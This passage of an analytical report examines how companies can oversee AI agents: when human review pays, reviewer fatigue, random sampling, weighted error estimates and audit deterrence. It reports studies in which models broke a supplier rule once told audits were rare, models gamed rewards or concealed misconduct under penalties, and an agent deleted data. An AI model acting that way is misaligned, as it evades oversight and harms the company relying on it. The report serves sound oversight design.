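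Human reviewers often lack this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 31 of these, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Too many approval requests can therefore lead users to turn review off.

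### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a share *b* of actions is bad, and stopping a bad action avoids a loss of *L*. A reviewer with catch rate *c* then saves *b* × *c* × *L* per action on average. If a review costs *r*, counting the reviewer's time, the delay and the interruption, review before execution pays when

*b* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar rule. In their model, a reviewer should check an AI's draft only if the chance that it contains an error, multiplied by the review's effectiveness and the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time.

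The table applies the rule to three of the kettle company's actions. The costs, losses and 1% base rate are all assumptions. To keep the sums simple, *r* includes only the reviewer's time, which is 30 seconds for the email and the refund and ten minutes for the deletion. The two catch rates are roughly the 60% from Yan's experiment and the 13.6% from Anthropic's.

| Action | Cost of review | Loss avoided | Saving per review at 60% | Saving per review at 13.6% | Catch rate needed to break even |
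|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email | $0.25 | $10 | $0.06 | $0.01 | Impossible (250%) |
| $60 refund | $0.25 | $60 | $0.36 | $0.08 | 42% |
| Bulk database deletion | $5 | $50,000 | $300 | $68 | 1% |

Reviewing the routine email costs more than it saves, even if the reviewer catches every mistake, because the average loss is only 10 cents per email. The refund is worth reviewing at the higher catch rate but not at the lower one. Review is worthwhile for refunds above about $42 if the clerk is attentive, but only above about $184 if the clerk catches 13.6% of mistakes.

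Reviewing the deletion saves more than it costs at either catch rate, but at 13.6%, about 86 of every 100 bad deletions still go through. The rule compares review only with doing nothing, and another safeguard may be better value. If a tested backup reduced the loss from $50,000 to $500, a review at the 60% catch rate would cost $5 and save only $3 on average.

The refund result is also sensitive to its assumptions. Wrong refusals add (1 − *b*) × *f* × *w* to the cost of each review, where *f* is the false alarm rate and *w* is the cost of one wrong refusal. If clerks wrongly refuse 6% of good refunds and each mistake costs $3, the cost per review rises from 25 cents to about 43 cents, which is more than the 36 cents each review saves. Review would also lose money if the base rate were 0.5%.

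The rule uses averages, which is reasonable for refunds but less so for a loss that would close the company. It also treats mistakes as unrelated. If one fault is about to cause 500 wrong refunds, a clerk who spots the fault in the first one may save $30,000 rather than $60.

### Whose judgment of risk?

The base rate of bad actions depends on who labels them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance) who labelled the same 125 actions by a coding agent. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. Sending the rest for review would mean reviewing 38 actions by the pragmatic reviewer's judgment and 80 by the cautious one's, which would more than double the company's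 reviewing bill.

These were models playing characters meant to differ, so the 0.52 is weak evidence of how much real reviewers disagree. Still, the three students who labelled Pochampally's scenarios all agreed on only about half of them. Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from testing to security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between the kinds of work for only 2.1%. Some of the variation between developers presumably reflects the projects they work on, but it suggests that two people in the same job could set very different limits for the same agent.

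A written policy probably reduces disagreement between reviewers, because "does this refund exceed $100?" leaves much less room for argument than "is this refund risky?" In *LatentRiskBench*, two people who labelled cases against stated company policies reached an agreement of 0.90. That figure isn't fairly comparable with 0.52, because the researchers built the cases to have definite answers.

### When more review lets more harm through

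The break-even rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but each review may affect how well the person does the next one. This idea comes from research on learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most early methods assumed the expert was equally accurate all day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) added unequal costs for different errors and a limit on each expert's workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) let accuracy change with workload, so that the expert first improves with practice and then tires. The experts in that study were also simulated.

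Turan applies the idea to agents. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of *C* reviews, and then gets worse:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of reviews so far. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer on the 45th review is 20 over capacity and has a reliability of 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, meaning a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous action. From the 65th review onwards, the chance stays at 20%.

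In the simulation, an automated guard gives each of the 125 actions a risk score. Actions below a chosen threshold run at once, and the rest go to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low or because the tired reviewer approved it. A lower threshold reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. Turan tried different thresholds and found that the best one never sent everything to the reviewer:

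| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions instead of all of them reduced the share of dangerous actions let through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity and adjusting the escalation rate to match reduced it to 22%. On these assumptions, a second reviewer could help more than a better threshold.

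Adding reviews can reduce the number of mistakes caught, as an invented example shows. A clerk at the kettle company reviews 50 large refunds a day, 5 of which are bad, and catches 4. The company then adds 150 routine emails, one of which is bad, and the clerk's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. The clerk now does four times as many reviews but catches only 3 of the 6 bad actions, one fewer than before.

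Extra reviews do harm when they come before a dangerous action and use up the reviewer's attention. In Turan's formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so a review added at the end of the day can only help. If the clerk had checked the 50 refunds first, the emails could not have made the result worse.

This is a simulation on 125 actions with an assumed fatigue curve and no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The curve also overestimates fresh reviewers, who in reality miss many bad actions from the start. Deployers can't use the 64% as a guide either. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, so a high escalation rate was bound to do well. Where one action in a hundred is bad, the best rate could be far lower.

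Extra reviews could have a similar effect even on someone who never tires. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that time spent on one item delays everything behind it, so a reviewer with a long queue has good reason to check fewer items and check them less thoroughly. In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue, and the reviewer raises the minimum chance of error for checking a draft from 11% to 33%. This too is a model, without workplace data.

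Some evidence suggests that real reviewers behave this way. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. But nobody checked whether the approved code was bad, and some reviewers may have learned, correctly, that an agent's work was usually fine. These findings and the fall in catch rates over a session in Anthropic's study make a limit on reviewer capacity plausible, but they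 don't show that a company has stopped fewer bad actions by reviewing more.

### What a human study would have to measure

Researchers who want to replace the assumed curve with a measured one would need to randomly assign reviewers to lighter and heavier workloads and plant errors at known points in the queue. The catch rate at each point would be the share of planted errors that reviewers stop, and the false alarm rate would be the share of good actions they refuse. The study would also have to account for reviewers improving early on as they learn the job, and test how much a break helps them recover. Turan wants human reviewers to label the actions as well, to find out how much they disagree.

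*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar tests of human approval, in which the system stops the seeded error from taking effect even if the reviewer approves it. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Reid and colleagues would also record the age of the oldest requests in the queue. With these figures, a company could base its staffing limits on how its own reviewers perform rather than on a formula.

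Such a study would take many hours of review because bad actions have to be rare for the test to be realistic. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 40% one takes roughly 100 seeded errors at each workload. If one request in a hundred is a seeded error, that means 10,000 reviews per workload, or 83 hours at 30 seconds each. Seeding errors more often would shorten the study, but reviewers would begin to expect them.

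## What does reviewing a random sample of actions achieve?

A company that can't afford to have people review every action can have them review a random sample. This stops few bad actions, but a law, a contract or the company's own policy might still require it for its other benefits. It gives an estimate of the error rate that doesn't depend on the agent or the automated reviewer, can reveal kinds of failure that nobody wrote a rule for, and keeps a person answerable for what the agent does.

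### How many bad actions does a sample stop?

Suppose the kettle company holds a random share *s* of its agent's actions until a clerk approves them, and the clerk's catch rate is *d*. The clerk stops a bad action only if it is in the sample and the clerk recognises it, so the share of bad actions stopped is *s* × *d*.

If a clerk reviews a random 5% of actions and catches 90% of the bad ones in the sample, the review stops 4.5% of all bad actions. If the clerk catches 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, it stops 0.7%. For an agent that proposes ten bad refunds a week, the first clerk stops about one every two weeks and the second about one every 15 weeks.

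Reviewing a sample after the fact stops no bad actions directly, but it can prevent later harm when bad actions share a cause. Suppose a fault makes the agent pay twice on 1% of its 1,000 weekly refunds, and a clerk with a 90% catch rate reviews a random 50 each week. The chance of catching at least one double payment in one week is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.9)⁵⁰, or 36%. The cumulative chance is 60% by the end of the second week and 96% by the end of the seventh, by which time 70 double payments have gone out. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the chance after seven weeks is only 38%.

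*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and spots 80% of the deficiencies in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given deficiency in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three. The book recommends raising the detection rate instead of hiring more auditors. Increasing the share inspected or the detection rate by the same proportion improves the chance of finding a deficiency equally, so this advice depends on better detection being cheaper than more inspection. That is plausible for the automated compliance checks the book describes, but less certain for human reviewers.

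### How many actions does someone need to review?

Let *p* be the base rate. Each randomly chosen action has a *p* × *d* chance of being a bad action that the reviewer recognises, so the chance of finding none in *n* reviews is (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company needs to bring that down to 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

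*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p* × *d*)

| Base rate | Reviews needed at a 100% catch rate | At 90% | At 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 330 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,300 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 33,000 | 220,000 |

The kettle company's agent takes about 200 consequential actions a day, so a 5% sample is ten reviews a day. If one action in 1,000 is bad, a clerk who catches 90% of the bad actions they review can expect to find three in 11 months, after 3,300 reviews. The agent takes about 66 bad actions in that time. A clerk who catches only 13.6% would need six years to expect to find three.

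Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, the formula simplifies to roughly 3 ÷ (*p* × *d*) when bad actions are rare. This also gives the rule of three. A reviewer who catches every bad action and finds none in *n* reviews can say with 95% confidence that the base rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 clean reviews, the limit is 1%, because a true rate of 1% or higher would produce a clean run that long no more than 5% of the time.

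If a reviewer misses some bad actions, the upper limit on the base rate is 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*), where *n* is the number of actions reviewed and *d* is the share of bad actions the reviewer catches. With a catch rate of 13.6%, 300 clean reviews are consistent with a base rate of up to 7.4%, so a company could report a perfect record while one action in 14 was bad.

When a sample contains bad actions, the company can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of bad actions. Across repeated samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The table assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that 1% of the reviewed actions are bad.

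| Actions taken | Share reviewed | Number reviewed | 95% interval for the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The estimate gets more precise down the table even though the share reviewed falls. Its margin of error depends on √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which doesn't include the total number of actions. The total matters only when the sample is a large share of it. For example, reviewing half of all actions makes the interval about 30% narrower than this formula gives.

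A required minimum number of reviews therefore makes more sense than a required percentage, which would suit almost no company. Under a 5% rule, a company whose agent takes 1,000 actions would review only 50, too few to learn much. If the agent takes ten million actions, the company would have to review 500,000, which would take more than 4,000 hours at 30 seconds each, even though 10,000 reviews would give a good estimate.

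The number of reviews needed also depends on how rare the errors are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used 200 human labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a question-answering benchmark (80.54%), with a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. That error is small for a model that gets about one question in five wrong. But if one action in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no bad actions.

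### Two ways to misread a sample

A company that checks its results every day and stops when they look good will be too confident in them. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 evaluations and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 episodes. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the evaluations. A confidence sequence, which is designed for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. The simpler solution is to choose the number of reviews in advance and wait until they are done.

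Clustered errors are harder to deal with. One mistake can lead an agent to make several more in the same task, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls a cascade. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks of ten actions each, and 10 of the 10,000 actions are bad. A reviewer who draws 3,000 individual actions at random, and recognizes every bad action in the sample, has a 97% chance of finding at least one, however the bad actions are distributed across tasks.

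But a reviewer often has to read a whole task to judge any part of it. A sample of 300 whole tasks also covers 3,000 actions, and it still has a 97% chance of including at least one of the ten bad actions if they fall in ten different tasks. If they all fall in one task, the chance drops to 30%. Clustering also makes last month's results a weaker guide to next month, because ten bad actions with one cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

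Ignoring clusters can create false findings too. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems working on ten tasks from each of 40 collections of code. Treating all 400 tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% when each collection was treated as a unit.

### Is the estimate really independent?

An automated reviewer can check every action for very little money, so a company might prefer to count the actions it flags and correct for its known error rates. But those rates may not hold for a different agent. Ameur and colleagues tested this kind of correction on four agents in a partly synthetic benchmark, where a language model judged whether each agent had succeeded. Correcting the judge's verdicts with error rates measured once gave success rates off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four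 agents correctly in 250 attempts. With a random human audit, the largest bias was under 0.3 points.

The benchmark's numbers are only illustrative, but real data show signs of the same problem. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three automated judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest tasks and only 18% to 48% on the longest.

The audit measures the automated reviewer's mistakes on the agent in question. Suppose the automated reviewer flags 40 of 10,000 actions as bad. A person then examines a random 1,000 and finds 10 bad actions that the automated reviewer had passed and 2 acceptable ones that it had flagged. The automated reviewer therefore undercounted by 8 in the sample, which scales up to 80 across all 10,000. The corrected estimate is 120 bad actions, or 1.2%, instead of 0.4%. On average this method gives the right answer however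 poor the automated reviewer is, although a better one makes the estimate more precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses a similar two-stage design to work out how many human ratings a study needs, and notes that there is very little guidance on how much human oversight to retain.

A panel of automated judges still needs human review if the judges make the same mistakes. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of a three-judge panel rose to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more alike, but stayed below 1 point with a 10% human audit.

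The strongest objection is that the estimate depends on the human reviewer's accuracy. Ameur and colleagues assume that the human labels are correct. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions and raises no false alarms would put the base rate of bad actions at 0.14% when the true rate was 1%. False alarms raise the estimate. If the base rate is 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 2% of good ones will mark 2.1% of actions as bad, about 21 times the true rate.

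The company can remove most of the false alarms by having a second person check the flagged actions, about 21 in every 1,000. Misses are harder to correct because nobody rechecks the actions a reviewer passed, but seeded errors can help. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors, dividing the observed error rate by 0.6 gives a better estimate, as long as the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

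Sampling also leaves more time for each review. In about eight hours, a clerk can check 1,000 refunds for 30 seconds each or 50 for ten minutes each. If the extra time raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 90%, quickly checking every refund would still stop three times as many bad ones, but slowly checking the sample would give a much more accurate estimate of the error rate. It is uncertain whether ten minutes would help that much, because people working on an agent's code with no time limit fixed only 39% of its silent defects.

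A company that already has an automated reviewer mostly wants to know what gets past it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) measures the error rate among the answers that a system would release without human review, because a sample of all its answers would include some that never reach anybody. A better automated reviewer leaves fewer errors to find. If 10 of 10,000 actions are bad and the automated reviewer stops 83% of the bad ones, fewer than two remain among roughly 9,950 approved actions. A person who catches 90% of the bad actions they review would need about 19,500 reviews for a 95% chance of finding one, nearly twice as many actions as there are. The company could still conclude from 3,000 clean reviews that the rate of bad actions among those approved is probably below about 0.11%.

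### Failures that nobody anticipated

Rules can only select actions that somebody thought might be risky. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because developers build agents to work flexibly across many uses. A random sample can include any action, even one that no rule flags. For example, suppose the kettle company's agent begins adding "frequent complainer" to customer records and later treats those customers less generously. No rule would hold a one-line note for approval, but a clerk who saw two or three such notes in the sample might ask what they were for.

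But random review is an inefficient way to find errors. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which each task had one planted error and only one tool call could be checked. Checking the call in which a second model had the least confidence led to a repair in 92% of tasks on one benchmark and 65% on another. Checking a random call led to a repair in 42% and 40%. The results for random checks suggest that the tasks had only a few calls each. In a task with 100 calls, a single random check would find the planted error 1% of the time.

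The comparison is fair for errors that the second model can detect. If a kind of error doesn't lower that model's confidence, targeted checks will keep missing it, whereas random checks will eventually reach it. But for a failure that affects one action in 10,000, that could take 33,000 reviews, and a reviewer who has never seen the problem before may not recognise it. Random review is therefore most likely to reveal failures that are fairly common but that nobody has noticed. Customers will report many other failures themselves, such as missing refunds, but they are much less likely to complain about a note they cannot see.

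### Who answers for the agent?

Reid and colleagues consider whether a company could evaluate an agent like an apprentice, by letting evidence of its performance build up over time. They point out that an agent can't be fined, fired or sued, and they recommend linking every agent to a named owner who is accountable for how it behaves. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people, partly so that staff stay engaged and keep the skills that oversight requires.

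But a company can name an owner without sampling anything, and checking a sample does not make the reviewer responsible for the actions outside it. A clerk who checks 5% of refunds can't fairly be held responsible for the 95% that nobody checked. If the clerk also can't stop the agent, they are mainly there to take the blame. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause the work, revoke the agent's access and roll back its actions.

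Accountability fits better with the person who decides how much to review and whether the agent keeps running. If that person receives no information about the agent's errors, they are accountable mostly in name. The sample gives them evidence to act on, and if they receive an error rate every month, they can't credibly claim ignorance when it doubles. Still, this is the weakest of the arguments for random human review in particular, since incident reports or a well-tested automated reviewer could also inform them.

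Reid and colleagues suggest a useful check on whether anyone can answer for an agent's work. The company takes a sample of finished work and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. If they can't, reviewing more actions will not solve the problem, because the records are inadequate or the work is too hard to follow.

### Does the chance of review deter bad actions?

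A tax authority audits few returns, but the possibility of an audit deters many other people from cheating. If agents responded the same way, a small sample could prevent far more harm than *s* × *d* implies. Economists study this kind of deterrence with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the idea to training. One model answers a question, and a second model decides whether to have the answer audited. Suppose misconduct brings a gain of *g*, and an audit that exposes it costs the offender *F*, which is the difference between the reward for passing and the reward for getting caught. With an audit probability of *a*, the expected penalty is *a* × *F*. It cancels out the gain when:

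*a* = *g* ÷ *F*

The same calculation applies to companies. Suppose a vendor runs the kettle company's agent and saves 50 cents per refund by skipping a policy check. If the contract charges the vendor $25 for each skipped check that an audit finds, auditing just over 2% of refunds makes skipping unprofitable. If auditors sometimes make mistakes, the company has to audit more often. In a simple version of the calculation by Agarwal and colleagues, the company divides the 2% by the auditor's catch rate minus its false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the company must audit 2.3% of refunds if the auditor catches 90% of skipped checks, and 17% if the auditor catches 13.6%.

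According to the formula, a rare audit with a heavy penalty deters as well as a frequent one with a light penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this while training a small model. The model normally earned its reward from an imperfect automated score. An audit replaced that score with a more reliable one and fined the model if the first had been much too generous. Wang and colleagues kept the average fine constant and varied the audit rate. They then had other models compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training:

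| Audit rate | Size of fine (relative units) | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, and auditing 2% of answers was barely better than auditing none. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a rare, very large penalty lets a few examples dominate the training. Random audits did about as well, per audit, as audits aimed at suspicious answers. Random checks may therefore be good at shaping behaviour, even though they are poor at finding a particular error. These audits were automated, and the model was far smaller than those that run commercial agents.

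It also matters whether the model can influence its own chance of an audit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a simulation in which the audit depended on what the model disclosed, and leaving things out was the best strategy in 39.7% of cases. When the chance of an audit was at least 10% whatever the model disclosed, honesty was the best strategy in 98.4% of cases. However, *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that penalties can leave some misconduct concealed instead of removing it.

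All of this happens during training, when rewards and penalties change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once an agent is deployed, its model's weights are usually fixed. If nobody tells the model about the audits, nothing in its input depends on the sampling rate, so it will behave the same whether people review none of its actions or half of them. The audits can deter mistakes only indirectly, for example if the developer uses the findings to train the next version or the vendor has to pay for the mistakes found.

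Telling a deployed model about audits could backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant under a rule that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. With only the rule in the instructions, ten of the models complied every time. When the researchers added to the instructions that audits were random and unlikely, with a fine of $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Five models did not change. None improved, but most had already complied every time.

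The saving and the fine were both $2,400, so by the formula the expected gain would have disappeared only if an audit were certain. Some models apparently treated the fine as a low price for the saving. The company would also have paid the fine, so the models had nothing of their own at stake. A simple rule enforced in software is probably safer than a warning about spot checks.

Inspection games do support a required minimum in another way, because when inspection succeeds in reducing errors, the inspector has less reason to keep inspecting. In one of the training runs by Agarwal and colleagues, the answering model improved until errors became less common, and the auditing model, which was penalized for inspecting, skipped inspection 99.7% of the time. The remaining errors then went unnoticed. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues propose having a more reliable judge check every flagged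 answer and a random share of the unflagged ones, chosen after the answer is final. They did not test the proposal.

A company faces the same temptation. After a year of clean reviews, the clerk who does them looks like an unnecessary expense, but if the company ends the reviews, it may not notice when a model update makes the agent worse. Requiring a minimum number of reviews would keep someone checking the agent's actions. Clerks could still meet that quota by clicking "approve" all day, so the requirement would also have to cover the share of seeded errors they catch.

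## Which actions should people review, and at what rate?

The kettle company can use confirmation gates, an automated reviewer and random samples together, because each suits different actions. Its agent takes about 200 consequential actions a day. A few could do lasting damage, a few more look doubtful, and the rest are routine refunds and emails. The volumes and review times below are assumptions, and another company would use its own.

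### Reducing the number of reviews

Before setting review rates, the company can reduce the number of actions that need human review. Narrowing the agent's permissions usually reduces it the most. If the payment software allows only one refund per order, capped at the order's price, nobody has to check for double payments. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar limit when one agent hands work to another. The second agent should receive only the permissions its task needs, and software should check its authority again at every privileged action. At PocketOS, a token that could manage web addresses but not delete volumes would have prevented the deletion without human review.

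The company can also hold refunds and emails for an hour before sending them. This gives a clerk time to cancel mistakes, though it doesn't reduce the number of reviews.

Drafts work well for messages that a person would want to read anyway, such as a reply to a customer who threatens to sue. The agent writes the draft, and a clerk edits and sends it. This saves writing time but not review time, and it provides no protection if the clerk sends the draft without reading it.

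Reviewing actions in batches helps when many of them have the same cause. Suppose a shipment of cracked kettles leads to 40 complaints. A clerk can review one list of 40 refunds instead of 40 separate prompts, and a $600 refund or a repeated name is easier to spot in a list of $60 refunds. But one careless approval would pay out $2,400, so the clerk should spend several minutes checking the list.

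The clerk could instead approve a plan before the agent starts, such as "refund every order from this shipment, up to $60 each, and send this apology". Reid and colleagues raise plan approval as one possible way to manage the risks of general-purpose agents. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people object to plans more often than to single commands. However, approving a plan protects the company only if software compares each later tool call with the plan and holds any that don't fit. Software can easily enforce a limit like "up to $60 each", but a plan to "tidy up the duplicate records" is harder to enforce because it could cover almost anything.

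### A policy for the kettle company

The first step is to gate every irreversible, high-stakes action, which means a person approves it before it runs. For the kettle company, these actions are deletions of customer records, emails to large groups and refunds above $200, about five a day in total.

Everything else goes to an automated reviewer, which approves the action or escalates it to a clerk. It escalates about five actions a day, and these also wait for the clerk.

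That leaves 190 actions that the automated reviewer approved. A clerk checks a random 10% of the refunds and 5% of the emails, ideally within the one-hour delay. The company also adds one seeded error to the queue each day.

| Group | Actions a day | Share reviewed | Reviews a day | Minutes each | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record deletions and mass emails | 1 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
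| Refunds above $200 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Escalated by the automated reviewer | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Other refunds | 90 | 10% | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Other emails | 100 | 5% | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Seeded errors | | | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 12% | 25 | | 103 |

The policy takes about 103 minutes a day, or 52 hours a month. If the clerk spent that time approving all 200 actions, each would get about half a minute.

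The $200 limit follows from the break-even rule. At $30 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1. If 1% of refunds are bad and reviewers catch 60% of those, a review saves more than it costs on refunds above $167. Reviewing escalated actions is easier to justify because more of them are bad. If one in six is bad, a five-minute review costs $2.50 and saves an average of $6 on a $60 refund. The random reviews cost $2 each and save an average of only 36 cents on a $60 refund, so the company is mostly paying for information.

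The company also has to decide how doubtful an action must be before the automated reviewer escalates it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* gives a reason to be cautious about relying on the reviewer's own score, for example by letting through anything above 0.9. In a test on questions about financial reports, rules that released answers after consistently high scores either exceeded a 5% error limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers. Raising the threshold doesn't guarantee a lower error rate among the released answers, because the reviewer can be confidently wrong.

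The same study used human judgments to set the threshold. Experts graded the answers that various thresholds would have released, and a statistical test ruled out any threshold not shown to keep errors below 5%. The study then used the remaining threshold that released the most answers. As the experts graded more answers, the share released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. People still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions, so a company that wants a proven error limit may have to accept much less automation than it hoped for.

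A looser escalation threshold can make an agent less safe. In *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), which tested an agent on records of business cases, relaxing the threshold cut human interventions from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, but the share of cases completed safely fell from 55.6% to 45.2%. At a setting between those two, the agent handled 42.3% of cases without escalating, but only 16.1% without either escalating or taking a wrong step. The agent was not very accurate, so these figures won't apply to a better one, but they show why a company shouldn't assume an agent made no mistakes just because it didn't escalate.

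### One error rate from unequal samples

A clerk who reviews every doubtful action and only a few routine ones will see far more bad actions than the agent's average. To recover the overall rate, the company weights each reviewed action by the inverse of its chance of selection. A refund with a 10% chance of review stands for 10 refunds, and an email with a 5% chance stands for 20 emails. Here is an invented month:

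| Group | Actions | Reviewed | Bad actions found | Weight | Estimated bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated or escalated | 300 | 300 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Other refunds | 2,700 | 270 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Other emails | 3,000 | 150 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 6,000 | 720 | 23 | | 60 |

The estimated error rate is 60 ÷ 6,000, or 1%. Dividing the 23 bad actions by the 720 reviews would overstate it more than threefold, at 3.2%. The estimate is rough, because one more bad email in the sample would have raised it to 1.3%. It also includes only the bad actions that the clerk recognised, so the company should correct it with the catch rate from the seeded errors.

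In this month, review before execution stopped 20 of the estimated 60 bad actions. Spending half a minute on every action would have stopped 36 if reviewers caught 60% of bad actions, but only about 8 if they caught 13.6%. The policy stops more bad actions than this hurried review only if hurried reviewers catch less than a third of them. Even if they catch more, the policy may prevent more harm because it gives more time to the actions that could do the most damage.

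*Dear Algo* (2026) describes a real audit of this kind, for a search and recommendation system. An automated judge had rated 2,212 results irrelevant, 14,138 partly relevant and 32,526 relevant. The auditors reviewed 90, 120 and 90 of these respectively, which oversampled the rare irrelevant group. In an overall estimate, each reviewed result from the irrelevant group therefore represents about 25 results, and each from the relevant group about 361. The human raters agreed unanimously on only 118 of the 300 results they reviewed, and weighting cannot resolve their disagreement on the rest.

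The weights are valid only if the company selects actions at random and every action has a known probability of selection above zero. A clerk who picks out refunds that "look odd" may find more mistakes, but nobody can say what chance each refund had of being selected. The clerk should still report these mistakes but leave them out of the calculation. If the company stops sampling emails, it can't estimate their error rate from the sample, whatever weights it uses.

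A company could group actions by the automated reviewer's confidence even if that confidence is unreliable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains that the estimate is valid because actions are selected at random within each group and the results are weighted afterwards. A poor division only makes the estimate less precise.

The company gets the most precise estimate by reviewing more actions where the outcome is harder to predict. Ameur and colleagues derive a review rate proportional to √(*m*(1 − *m*)), with a set minimum, where *m* is the predicted chance of a good outcome. Under this rule, a group in which 10% of actions are bad gets about three times the review rate of a group in which 1% are bad. Kim similarly assigns fewer human reviews where the automated judge predicts people's ratings well, and finds that this saves most when the judge is good at some kinds of rating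 and poor at others.

Fine-tuning these rates may help only a little. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, reviewing everything at the same rate gave an estimate with only 7.7% more variance than the ideal allocation. With 20,000 episodes, learning the rates from a pilot sample was no better than using a single rate. The kettle company would need more than three months to accumulate 20,000 actions, so it can choose a few round numbers and keep them.

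### What a reviewer needs to see

The four minutes are useful only if the clerk has the facts. Tests by Cong and colleagues, in which the final action looked innocent, suggest that access to the agent's earlier steps is not enough. A rule-based checker that read those steps without combining them still missed 92% of the violations. Cong and colleagues tested automated checkers, but a clerk with four minutes to read a 40-page log is unlikely to do much better.

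The auditor that caught 96% of the violations tracked the content the agent had gathered, where it was going, who had approved what, how sensitive the data was and whether the action still served the original request. For a refund, the clerk's screen could show:

- the customer's complaint, in the customer's own words
- the order, its price and any earlier refunds
- the part of the refund policy that applies
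- the exact amount and the account that will receive it
- whether the company can still cancel or reverse the payment.

For a mass email, the clerk needs the final text, the number of recipients, how the agent chose them and whether the draft used any internal documents.

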